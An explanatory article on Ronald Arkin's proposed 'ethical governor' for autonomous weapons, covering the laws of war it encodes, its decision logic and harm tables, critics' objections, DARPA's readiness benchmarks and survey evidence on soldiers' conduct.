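# Objections to building military robots that follow the laws of war

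## What did the proposal promise, and who objects to it?

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each one. Since 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has proposed software to hold such weapons to the laws of war, the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought (also called international humanitarian law). Arkin argues that robots controlled this way could one day spare more civilians than human soldiers do. Several academics and human rights organisations answer that governments should ban the weapons, and the Red Cross wants a ban on some of them and strict limits on the rest.

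### Weapons that find their own targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, explains how an autonomous weapon selects its targets in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon's sensors register heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. So the person who switched it on does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

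The Israeli Harpy, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, works this way. It flies itself to a patrol area, searches for signals from hostile radars and destroys one with an explosive warhead, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). A person chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. The definition also covers much cruder devices, such as landmines, and a weapon can meet it without any artificial intelligence. In a 2017 paper for UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, Arkin counted at least 30 countries that had such systems or were developing them.

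The ICRC reports that militaries mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them and can intervene. The dispute over Arkin's proposal is about a more ambitious robot, one that could operate around people and choose which of them to shoot. Human Rights Watch meant robots like this when it wrote in 2012 that "fully autonomous weapons" did not yet exist. It listed the Harpy only as a forerunner, although the Harpy already counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

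### The rules a robot would have to obey

Most of the relevant rules are in the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I. The United States never joined it, but distinction, proportionality and military necessity count as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

A scenario in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, helps show what the rules require. An armed drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it has permission to attack. There is a hospital a short way to the west, an apartment building to the north, and a lone taxi just to the south.

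Distinction, the basic rule in Article 48, requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, never civilians or their property. The drone may therefore target the convoy but not the taxi. Under the rule of proportionality in Article 51, even an attack on a lawful target like the convoy is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the anticipated military advantage. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive". Article 57 also requires the attacker to take feasible precautions to check the target and reduce civilian harm, which here might mean waiting until the trucks have moved away from the hospital.

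Military necessity, which has no single article, permits only the force that a legitimate military aim requires and never excuses a breach of another rule. Article 41 protects anyone hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. If a driver climbs out of a burning truck with raised hands, the drone may no longer attack the driver, though it could lawfully have done so a moment earlier.

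Two further provisions matter for weapons that the drafters of 1977 did not foresee. The Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, is now in Article 1(2). Where no specific rule applies, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty but accepts a duty to carry out such reviews.

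Arkin's software is meant to enforce both the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its forces may or must use force in a given mission.

### Better than soldiers, not perfect

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that no autonomous system will be perfectly ethical on the battlefield, but that such systems can "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing". "Ethically" here means only keeping to the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and the comparison is with soldiers in similar circumstances. The thesis would still hold if a robot sometimes killed civilians unlawfully, provided that soldiers in its place would have done so more often.

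Arkin expects this because soldiers break the law often enough to leave plenty of room for improvement, and because a robot has no life of its own to protect and no anger or fear to cloud its judgement. He also thinks that armies will field autonomous weapons whatever anyone says, so the practical choice is between weapons with legal restraints built in and weapons without them.

Arkin uses the word "convinced" in the 2010 article but also admits that it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. The two are compatible if he is convinced that it is possible in principle but doubts whether engineers will get there. He lists several "daunting problems" in the same article, including three that the critics also stress: how to turn treaties into a form that a machine can use, how to tell combatants from noncombatants, and how to make clear who is responsible for what the robot does.

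The claim also narrowed in one respect as the debate went on. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin calls the standard attainable, "but not soon and not easily". He limits it to tightly bounded situations in wars between states, with robots working alongside soldiers, and does not offer it as a short-term answer to the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. This is a much smaller promise than a general replacement for infantry, and a fair test of the proposal has to judge it by that smaller promise.

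### An Army grant, a report and a book

Arkin took a proposal for the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006. Communications of the ACM reported that the office granted $300,000 over three years, with one year to survey opinion, one to design the system and one to build and test a prototype.

In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the final report to the Army, Arkin (2009) records that 56% of survey respondents rejected the taking of human life by an autonomous robot. The typical respondent was a well-educated Western man in his twenties or thirties who was well disposed towards robots. The sample does not represent the public, but its bias should, if anything, have favoured the robots. Two thirds of respondents also wanted robots to meet a higher ethical standard than soldiers, which fits Arkin's benchmark rather well.

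The design appeared in 2007 as a 117-page technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. Arkin described these first steps as "very preliminary" in the report's conclusions, which were reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), a post on the blog Schneier on Security. The book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* followed in May 2009. It sets out an ethical architecture, which is robot control software designed to keep the use of force within the law and the rules of engagement. Its best-known part, the ethical governor, checks each proposed attack and blocks those that break a rule. Park writes in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of the book for the law site Just Security, that Arkin's account of the programming starts from a hypothetical situation in which all the other necessary technologies already exist. That is a large assumption, because those technologies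 include reliable target recognition.

Philip Alston, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, called the book indispensable for supporters and opponents alike in comments alongside Park's synopsis. But he complained that years of Defense Department funding for Arkin's research had helped to soothe the consciences of people who want to minimise their own side's casualties and maximise the enemy's. The department was spending about $6 billion a year on unmanned systems in the years before 2012, while Arkin told Communications of the ACM that his grant was far smaller than any of his laboratory's earlier defence grants. This suggests the department had no great enthusiasm for the research, but Alston's objection is about how others can use Arkin's argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the grant. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since funded Arkin and colleagues,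 two of them at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, to develop scores for how ready a weapon is to comply with the law.

### The objectors

Organised opposition began in September 2009, a few months after the book came out, when the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Their mission statement called for urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots, including a possible prohibition on armed autonomous systems. It cited dangers to peace as well as to civilians. It also held that no machine should be allowed to decide to kill a person, in a clause that does not mention how well the machine would decide.

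Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School were concerned with protecting civilians. In *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012, they called on all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which nobody had yet built. They described Arkin's governor at some length, but argued that a robot equipped with such a mechanism would still lack the human qualities that the law relies on and would feel no compassion to hold it back. They also argued that leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops were safe, and that nobody could fairly be punished when a robot killed unlawfully.

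In April 2013 a coalition of civil society groups, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for that ban. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, which recounts the launch, adds an argument from human dignity and extends the case to policing. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has since refined its demand. The Turkish news site Anews reported in November 2026 that the coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others.

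The ICRC has reached much the same list through more strictly legal reasoning. It would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and any designed or used to target people. The rest could remain in use under human supervision, with limits on targets, area, duration and setting. Such rules might allow a radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy if its users kept it away from civilians, but they would prohibit Arkin's robot rifleman however well it performed.

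Arkin partly agrees with some of these critics. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards, but he thought an outright ban was premature and probably unenforceable. He argued that existing law, at least at first glance, already covered the weapons adequately.

### What better machines could and could not answer

Some objections are contingent, meaning that their force depends on what machines can do at a given date. For example, a robot that could tell frightened civilians from attackers more reliably than soldiers do, in realistic tests, would answer the objection that robots cannot make this distinction. Much of what Human Rights Watch says about distinction is contingent, although its 2012 wording, that a robot "could not" understand the intentions behind a person's actions, makes the limit sound permanent. Arkin replies that declaring a machine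 impossible does not prove that it is.

A contingent objection can still justify a ban today. In *Shaking the Foundations*, Human Rights Watch argues that, without a ban, states may deploy the weapons before the technology is good enough and set off an arms race. Someone who believes that Arkin's robot will eventually work could still find this argument persuasive.

A principled objection, by contrast, would apply even to a robot that never broke a rule. The clearest case is the argument from dignity, which holds that a machine cannot grasp the value of a human life and so wrongs even the enemy soldier whom it lawfully kills. The ICRC similarly argues that the law requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to judge for themselves whether it is lawful, and that they cannot delegate that judgement to a machine process. If that reading of the law is right, making the machine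 more accurate would not allow them to delegate the judgement to it.

The worries about responsibility and about easier wars fit neither description well. More accurate robots would cause fewer unlawful deaths but would not settle who is responsible for the rest, though new law or a clearer chain of command might. Improving the robots could also make war more likely, since a government that expects to lose few soldiers and kill few civilians has less reason to avoid it.

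Arkin's comparative thesis, if true, would therefore answer only some of the objections, though it would make the rest somewhat harder to defend. If robots do spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed, those who still want a ban must explain why it is worth those lives. Arkin directs this argument at Human Rights Watch in particular, which had spoken of a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities because they reduce civilian harm. He suggests that the same reasoning might one day make lawful robots obligatory. The parallel works well against contingent objections but is weaker against principled ones, because a person still chooses the target of a guided bomb.

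## How does the ethical governor decide whether a robot may fire?

The ethical governor is a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. Arkin named it after James Watt's steam engine governor, which keeps the engine running within safe bounds. The robot's other software can propose any attack, but no weapon fires unless the governor passes the command on. The governor can also change the weapon or the point of release to reduce the damage.

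Arkin's group at Georgia Tech had a working prototype of the governor by 2009. They tested it on a simulated drone in MissionLab, the laboratory's own simulator for robot missions. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview by Weng (2017), Arkin says the prototype was a proof of concept that nobody intended to field. He also says it is just one way to build such a system and that he never claimed it was the best.

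### From sensor readings to true-or-false statements

When the drone's sensors pick up a group of vehicles, the perception software assigns them a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ. People set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission. Briggs (2010), in the lecture slides *Governing Lethal Behavior*, writes the rule as a function. If λ is less than τ, the robot's response is empty. Otherwise, it may respond.

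Suppose the certainty threshold, τ, is 0.9. A certainty of 0.85 would block the attack, though the robot could still fly closer for a better look. Certainties of 0.91 and 0.99 would both pass, and the governor would then treat them the same, because its later steps use only the fact that the target is "discriminated". The estimate of civilian harm doesn't account for the remaining doubt, so a commander who wants more caution has to raise τ before take-off.

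All of this depends on whether λ is reliable. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, an overview written after the prototype, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner assume that machines can tell targets apart accurately, but admit that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations.

The governor next turns information from the robot's sensors, mission orders, maps and outside intelligence into logical assertions, each either true or false. Typical assertions are that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission permits attacks), that it is a convoy, or that it is close to a medical facility. The governor rebuilds the list every time the robot proposes an attack, so if a soldier surrenders between two shots and the sensors detect it, the second decision will take the surrender into account.

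### Prohibitions first, then orders

The rules are stored as constraints, which are short records with a part for people to read and a part for the machine to evaluate. This is the one that protects cultural landmarks:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Short name | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
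| Active | Yes |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Only the type, the active status and the logical form affect the decision. The governor uses the description to explain to an operator why it blocked an attack. In the description, the designers summarise the legal rule as a ban on attacking the landmark, but the logical form is slightly stricter because it forbids attacks on any target near the landmark.

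Prohibitions can come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, but obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement. The governor keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody can alter without two-key permission, and keeps the rules for a particular mission in short-term memory.

Arkin told Weng that his group encodes only the rules that matter for one narrow kind of mission, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He also likes using logic because the system can explain its reasoning to a person afterwards, which a neural network generally can't do.

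In plain pseudocode, the decision runs as follows:

```
WHILE people have authorised lethal force,
      military necessity exists,
      and someone has assumed responsibility:

    IF λ is below τ:
        do not fire (the robot may try to get a better view)

    ELSE IF any prohibition is true:
        do not fire
        IF the target has surrendered or is wounded:
            tell friendly forces to take a prisoner
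        ELSE:
            report and replan

    ELSE IF no obligation is true:
        do not fire, continue the mission

    ELSE:
        search for a weapon and release position
        IF the search finds an acceptable combination:
            fire
        ELSE:
            do not fire, continue the mission
```

The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it to attack. If neither kind of rule applies, the robot holds its fire, so it won't attack a lawful target that nobody has ordered it to attack. This gives less protection when the commander's orders are broad, and one order in the simulation simply required the drone to engage enemy convoys.

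If the governor blocks an attack, a separate component called the responsibility advisor gives the operator the reason. Communications of the ACM reported that two people could then override the refusal by signing off on the attack.

### How much harm is too much?

If the attack passes these checks, the governor still has to choose a weapon and a place to release it. The designers gave each weapon a set of invented statistics. These are the figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

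| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius for combatant casualties | Radius for noncombatant casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The radius for noncombatants is always twice the radius for combatants, so the software counts a civilian as a likely casualty at distances where it would not count a soldier. This makes the estimate of civilian harm more cautious.

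A second table sets out how much collateral damage the governor allows for each level of the target's military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Arkin told Weng that a human assigns this level.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
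| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The designers call these values purely hypothetical, and levels 3 and 4 are identical. Numerical limits do have a precedent in US military practice, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, which sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for the targeting decisions of language models, borrows this measure. It is unclear whether any table could capture what the law means by "excessive".

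The search combines the two tables:

```
Start with the weapon most likely to neutralise the target

REPEAT:
    FOR each release position that would neutralise the target:
        reject it if it breaks a prohibition
        otherwise estimate the harm
    Keep the position that causes the least harm

    IF the necessity table permits that much harm:
        return this weapon and position
    ELSE:
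        change to a less effective weapon

UNTIL no weapons are left, then refuse to fire
```

This step puts a weapon's effectiveness ahead of reducing civilian harm, although Arkin often describes it as minimising that harm. The software considers one weapon at a time, beginning with the most effective, and looks for the release position that would do the least harm. It moves on to a smaller weapon only if the first would do too much damage. Once it finds a combination that the table permits, it stops, without checking whether a smaller weapon would hurt fewer people.

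There is a case for this order, since a weapon with a 20% chance of success may need several shots, and an enemy convoy that escapes can kill people later. But the algorithm doesn't weigh either possibility against the extra civilian deaths.

### Soldiers in a cemetery, and a convoy near a hospital

The team demonstrated the governor in two scenarios. In both, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies along a fixed route and may attack enemy troops and vehicles inside two kill zones. The targets have a military necessity of 2. The drone's ordinary control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so any restraint has to come from the governor.

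In the first scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, the drone finds a muster of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor generates the assertions that the target is a muster, that the drone has properly identified it, that it is inside the kill zone and that it is close to a cultural landmark. The last assertion triggers the landmark prohibition, because the software classes a cemetery as a landmark. The governor suppresses the attack and reports which rule was responsible, and the drone continues its mission.

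The governor never uses the necessity table in this case. The drone would still be forbidden to fire at necessity level 5, because no military advantage can outweigh a prohibition. The stricter wording of the encoded rule also decides the outcome, because the drone was aiming at soldiers who were standing too close to the graves, not at the graves themselves.

In the second scenario, the enemy convoy is between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. At first, the order to engage convoys applies and no prohibition does, so the governor begins its search with the GBU-12, the more effective of the drone's two weapons.

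Some release positions would put the hospital within the radius for structural damage. The governor rejects these outright, because the law protects hospitals. Other positions would damage the apartment building. No prohibition covers that building, but it is full of people, so the harm would exceed what the table allows at level 2. Eventually the search finds a position from which the bomb would damage neither building but might still kill the people in the taxi. The software rates this as low collateral damage, which level 2 permits, and the drone drops the bomb.

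The decision depends heavily on the necessity number. At level 1, the governor would have to reject the GBU-12 bomb because no release position completely ruled out civilian casualties. It would then consider the Hellfire missile, whose radius for noncombatants is only 20 feet. If the taxi was further away than that, the drone could fire a missile, with a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy. If no position was safe for civilians, the drone would not fire.

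Level 3 also permits medium damage, but the governor would still choose the same bomb and position as at level 2, because the search has already found the least harmful position. The higher level would matter only if that position were unavailable. The governor could then accept a position that caused medium harm, whereas at level 2 it would have to try the Hellfire. Damaging the hospital would be unacceptable even at level 5.

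Whoever enters a 2 instead of a 1 for the target's value exposes the people in the taxi to a 2,000-foot casualty radius, although nothing on the ground has changed. This is perhaps the best evidence that the governor has no moral judgement of its own. It consistently applies a human decision about how much the target is worth.

The scenarios show that the program follows its rules when it is given correct information. In the simulation, the convoy really was a convoy and the taxi was clearly identifiable. Nobody was trying to deceive the drone, and no soldiers faced the same situations for comparison.

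### A variable called guilt

The governor is one of four parts of Arkin's ethical architecture. Besides the responsibility advisor, there are two that work before and after it.

Ethical behavioural control is meant to prevent the robot from proposing unlawful actions. A robot of this kind has many separate behaviours, each of which turns a stimulus into a response, and this component would put ethical limits on each one. Briggs compares it to not shovelling too much coal into the engine in the first place. It was the least developed part, and Briggs quotes Arkin's description of the design as "initial thoughts".

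The ethical adaptor responds to mistakes after they happen. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it can observe with the damage the governor predicted. If the observed damage is significantly greater, the adaptor increases a variable that the designers call guilt. Criticism from a human operator can also increase it. Arkin and colleagues say that the robot feels nothing. During a mission, the variable can only go up unless an operator overrides the adaptor. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive.

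The formula, adapted from a psychological model of human guilt, is

Guilt = a × (β − θ)

where β measures how bad the incident was, θ is the robot's own guilt threshold and *a* is a scaling factor that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. To find β, the adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds up the results. The weights in the prototype were:

| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
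| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's necessity allows | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's necessity allows | 25 |

In the team's example, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the robot sees a badly damaged building nearby. The adaptor treats each as an underestimate of one step. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the calculation leaves θ at zero:

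0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

This is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter has to use a missile on its next target and kills more civilians than it predicted, which raises its guilt level to the maximum of 100. It can't fire again until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission, although it can still fly reconnaissance.

The designers acknowledge that they chose these weights arbitrarily, so it would be unfair to criticise the exact numbers. But the adaptor's response depends more on errors of prediction than on deaths. Of the 77 points before scaling, the two deaths contribute 2 and the errors of prediction contribute 75. If the taxi's occupants in the convoy scenario had died just as the governor predicted, comparing the prediction with the outcome would have added no points. This emphasis on prediction errors makes sense for a device meant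 to detect when the robot's estimates have become unreliable, but the word "guilt" suggests something rather different.

The same incident would have added 77 points in a mission of low importance and 38.5 in one of high importance. The adaptor therefore allows the robot more room for error in important missions, and the governor already allows more collateral damage for high-necessity targets.

The adaptor does not learn about targets. Arkin told Weng that his group deliberately kept machine learning out of the field because they feared that a robot might start to generalise about whom it could attack. He accepts learning after a mission, when people can check the results. The team planned a step in which the robot's mistakes would lead to new prohibitions, but had not implemented it when they described the adaptor.

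### Other machines with rules built in

The Army project ended around 2010, and researchers have since developed the idea mostly for uses other than weapons. Arkin surveyed this work in his 2017 paper for UNODA. The philosopher Welsh used deontic logic, a logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, to extend the governor to new fields. Arkin's laboratory adapted it to a small robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, replacing the laws of war with rules from occupational therapy manuals.

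The military system most similar to the ethical governor comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, where Brutzman and colleagues designed checks for unmanned undersea vehicles. Their software draws up a plan and validates it, then monitors for violations while the vehicle carries it out. They tested it on searches that the vehicle had to complete without entering forbidden areas. This is much easier than Arkin's problem because the software can be given the coordinates of forbidden areas in advance, but not those of civilians.

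A simulation tests only the cases somebody thought to run. Dennis and colleagues address this weakness with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has some property in every case a model covers. They aim to guarantee that an unmanned civilian aircraft will always select the most ethical plan available, for instance when it is low on fuel or another aircraft strays into its path. Such a proof could strengthen a governor considerably by ruling out errors in its logic, but it would not reveal errors in perception, such as misidentifying a school bus as a troop carrier from camera images.

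A third approach, by Vanderelst and Winfield in Bristol, relies on prediction. Their robot simulates the consequences of its possible actions, evaluates them and chooses accordingly. They demonstrated this on two small humanoid robots, using a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Arkin's governor also uses prediction, but only within the limits that the prohibitions set. Winfield has since become doubtful about making ethical robots at all. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), he considers ethical rules for the people who make and use robots a much more pressing concern than ethics inside the robots.

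In 2017, Arkin thought battlefield use of this research was probably "a decade or two away". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for autonomous systems, says a military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. The governor would keep working in those conditions, but it would be using a kill zone, a certainty threshold and a necessity number that people had chosen earlier, perhaps for a situation that no longer existed.

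### DARPA tries to measure the result

The US government's main recent effort in this area aims to measure how well autonomous weapons behave, whatever software they run, rather than to build governors. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales, under a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The organisations are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a given system is to handle it. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, says the programme lasts 24 months and compares its planned rating scale to the Technology Readiness Levels,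 which engineers have used since the 1970s to rate the maturity of an invention.

Arkin reused his earlier convoy example for this programme. He presented *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* with Alan Wagner of Penn State and Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of Lockheed Martin in August 2025, at the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *CASE 2025 Workshop* on robot ethics. The paper proposes Autonomy Readiness Levels, each made up of a number and an optional letter. A 0 means that the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, a 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters stand for conduct that goes beyond what the law requires. An A, for example, stands for "double intention", the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that an attacker should actively try to reduce civilian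 deaths and accept some sacrifice to do so.

To reach a score, Arkin and colleagues start with the claim that the weapon acts ethically and divide it into smaller claims until a simulator can check each one. They then run many variants of a mission and combine the difficulty of the situation, the weapon's stated capabilities, and its behaviour in the simulation. The paper explains the method but reports no scores, and it labels its diagram of the claims as still under development.

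Their scale also doesn't test Arkin's original thesis that robots would do better than soldiers, because its baseline is a lawyer's view of the legal minimum. A weapon could be worse than a good infantry unit even if it scored well above 1, and it could be better than a bad unit with a score of exactly 1.

In automated testing, a simulator runs thousands of scenarios, too many for a person to decide in each one how to trade one value against another. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose calculating each value's weight from the simulation's own data. They assume that a commander has already approved a numerical scale for each value, such as civilian harm or risk to troops, and they leave the final choice of action to the commander.

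Their principle is that a value should count for more if it helps to tell the options apart, so casualties get less weight if they are high in every scenario. This is a reasonable way to separate similar options, but it would be a terrible measure of how much the deaths matter. They acknowledge that their weights are not the same as subjective importance.

The paper's first formula also seems to contradict the principle. It gives more weight to values with higher entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Suppose civilian harm varies equally under two courses of action, so its variance divides 50–50 and its entropy is 1. Risk to troops varies mostly under one of them, so its variance divides 90–10 and its entropy is about 0.47. According to the paper's explanation, risk to troops should get more weight because it is more informative. The formula instead gives it 32% of the weight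 and civilian harm 68%.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, describes the most detailed scoring system so far. It also uses the name Autonomy Readiness Level, but for a difficulty score of up to 100, with a confidence percentage. Several of the researchers work at Kitware, and others at Duality AI, which makes the simulator and had announced a year earlier that it was joining Kitware's ASIMOV team (Duality AI, 2025). In their example test, a drone passes if it detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames. The test is harder in fog, in rain, at high altitude or far from midday. The easiest of these conditions sets the difficulty score, so a drone gets no credit for flying in thick fog if the other conditions were easy.

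The score for a group of tests is the difficulty of the easiest one that the drone passed, and the confidence is the share of tests passed. The paper works through an example with two runs:

| | Test of difficulty 30 | Test of difficulty 50 | Test of difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

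The drone did worse in the second run but got a higher score, because the test it failed no longer lowers the score. Diller and colleagues intend people to read the score together with the confidence, which does fall, but a commander who looked only at the score would be misled. Each test in the example also has the same effect on the confidence, so failing to notice a civilian would lower it no more than failing to notice a truck. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a stricter arrangement for combat systems, in which a system has to reach a minimum standard on each of five separate criteria, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

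REBAR's designers demonstrated it by dividing the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI into 135 observable quantities and testing a simulated quadrotor. Its mission was to search an area for objects such as a mobile radar and report their locations. This is a useful trial of the scoring method, but the drone never had to decide whether to attack, the decision Arkin designed the governor to control.

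## Would machines treat civilians better than soldiers do?

Neither Arkin's simulations nor his readiness scale for DARPA compares robots with soldiers. His claim that robots could outperform soldiers therefore depends on reasons to expect restraint from a machine and on evidence of how soldiers behave under fire.

### Six reasons to expect restraint

In his 2010 article, Arkin gives six reasons why robots might one day do better than soldiers in the confusion of battle:

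1. Robots don't need to protect themselves. A robot that is unsure of its target can wait, and its commander can sacrifice it.
2. Engineers can give robots sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that works through walls.
3. Robots have no fear, anger or frustration to cloud their judgement.
4. Robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the picture they already have and to ignore whatever contradicts it. Arkin cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly, it is believed, for this reason.
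5. Computers can combine information from more sources than a person can, and much faster, before they fire.
6. A robot in a mixed team could watch everyone's conduct and report abuses. Soldiers who knew this might behave better.

All six are predictions about future machines. The first is probably the most persuasive. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint at night. The soldiers have seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened parent, and they may die if they wait. A robot could let the car come right up to it and risk only damage to itself. But the commander has to be willing to lose robots, and will be less willing as they get more expensive.

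The fourth reason is weaker, because software can rely on false information from people. Some of the ethical governor's facts come from mission orders and outside intelligence. If analysts have mistaken a wedding party for a gathering of fighters, the robot may have no information that would reveal the mistake.

A robot's lack of fear and anger is also not enough to show that it would treat civilians better than soldiers do. In 2005 Gordon Johnson, of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, told the New York Times that robots don't get hungry, aren't afraid and don't care if someone next to them has just been shot. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, replies that all of this is equally true of a landmine and of his washing machine. A landmine feels no fear or anger, yet it kills whoever steps on it. Removing these emotions removes one cause of unlawful killing but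 not others, such as mistakes about who is a lawful target.

### What troops in Iraq reported in 2006

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey of American troops in Iraq, published in the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The commander there had asked the Army Surgeon General's office to assess the troops' mental health. According to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006 and also held discussion groups. Earlier surveys in the series had not covered battlefield ethics, and commanders wanted to use the answers to improve training.

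Arkin quoted twelve of the findings. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops would have treated all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or get important information. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary.

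The Army published the results in May 2007. General David Petraeus, by then the commander in Iraq, responded with an open letter to the troops. "Adherence to our values distinguishes us from our enemy," he wrote, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

These numbers are alarming, but the most quoted ones (47%, 38% and 17%) measure attitudes. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so many of the soldiers who did not agree that noncombatants deserve respect may have picked the middle option. When the Army repeated the survey a year later, for the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), its researchers concentrated on reported behaviour, because psychologists had found only a weak link between attitudes and actions. In 2007 an official went much further, saying that the troops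 who had such thoughts did not act on them, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreating noncombatants.

The questions about behaviour have a more serious limitation for Arkin's purposes. They covered insults, damage to property, hitting and kicking, and units that bent or ignored their rules of engagement, but not whether the troops had killed a civilian. Arkin's robots are weapons, and a robot that never kicked anyone might still wrongly shoot more people than soldiers do.

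His closest figure for killing comes from a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans. All of the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Because this category combines witnesses with killers, a whole platoon could be counted if its members saw one man commit a murder.

The results also can't give a rate for all American troops in Iraq. The team concentrated on combat units, and in 2007, when the design was virtually identical, local commanders and medical staff picked the participants. Respondents decided for themselves what had been "necessary", and some may have kept quiet for fear of punishment even though the survey was anonymous.

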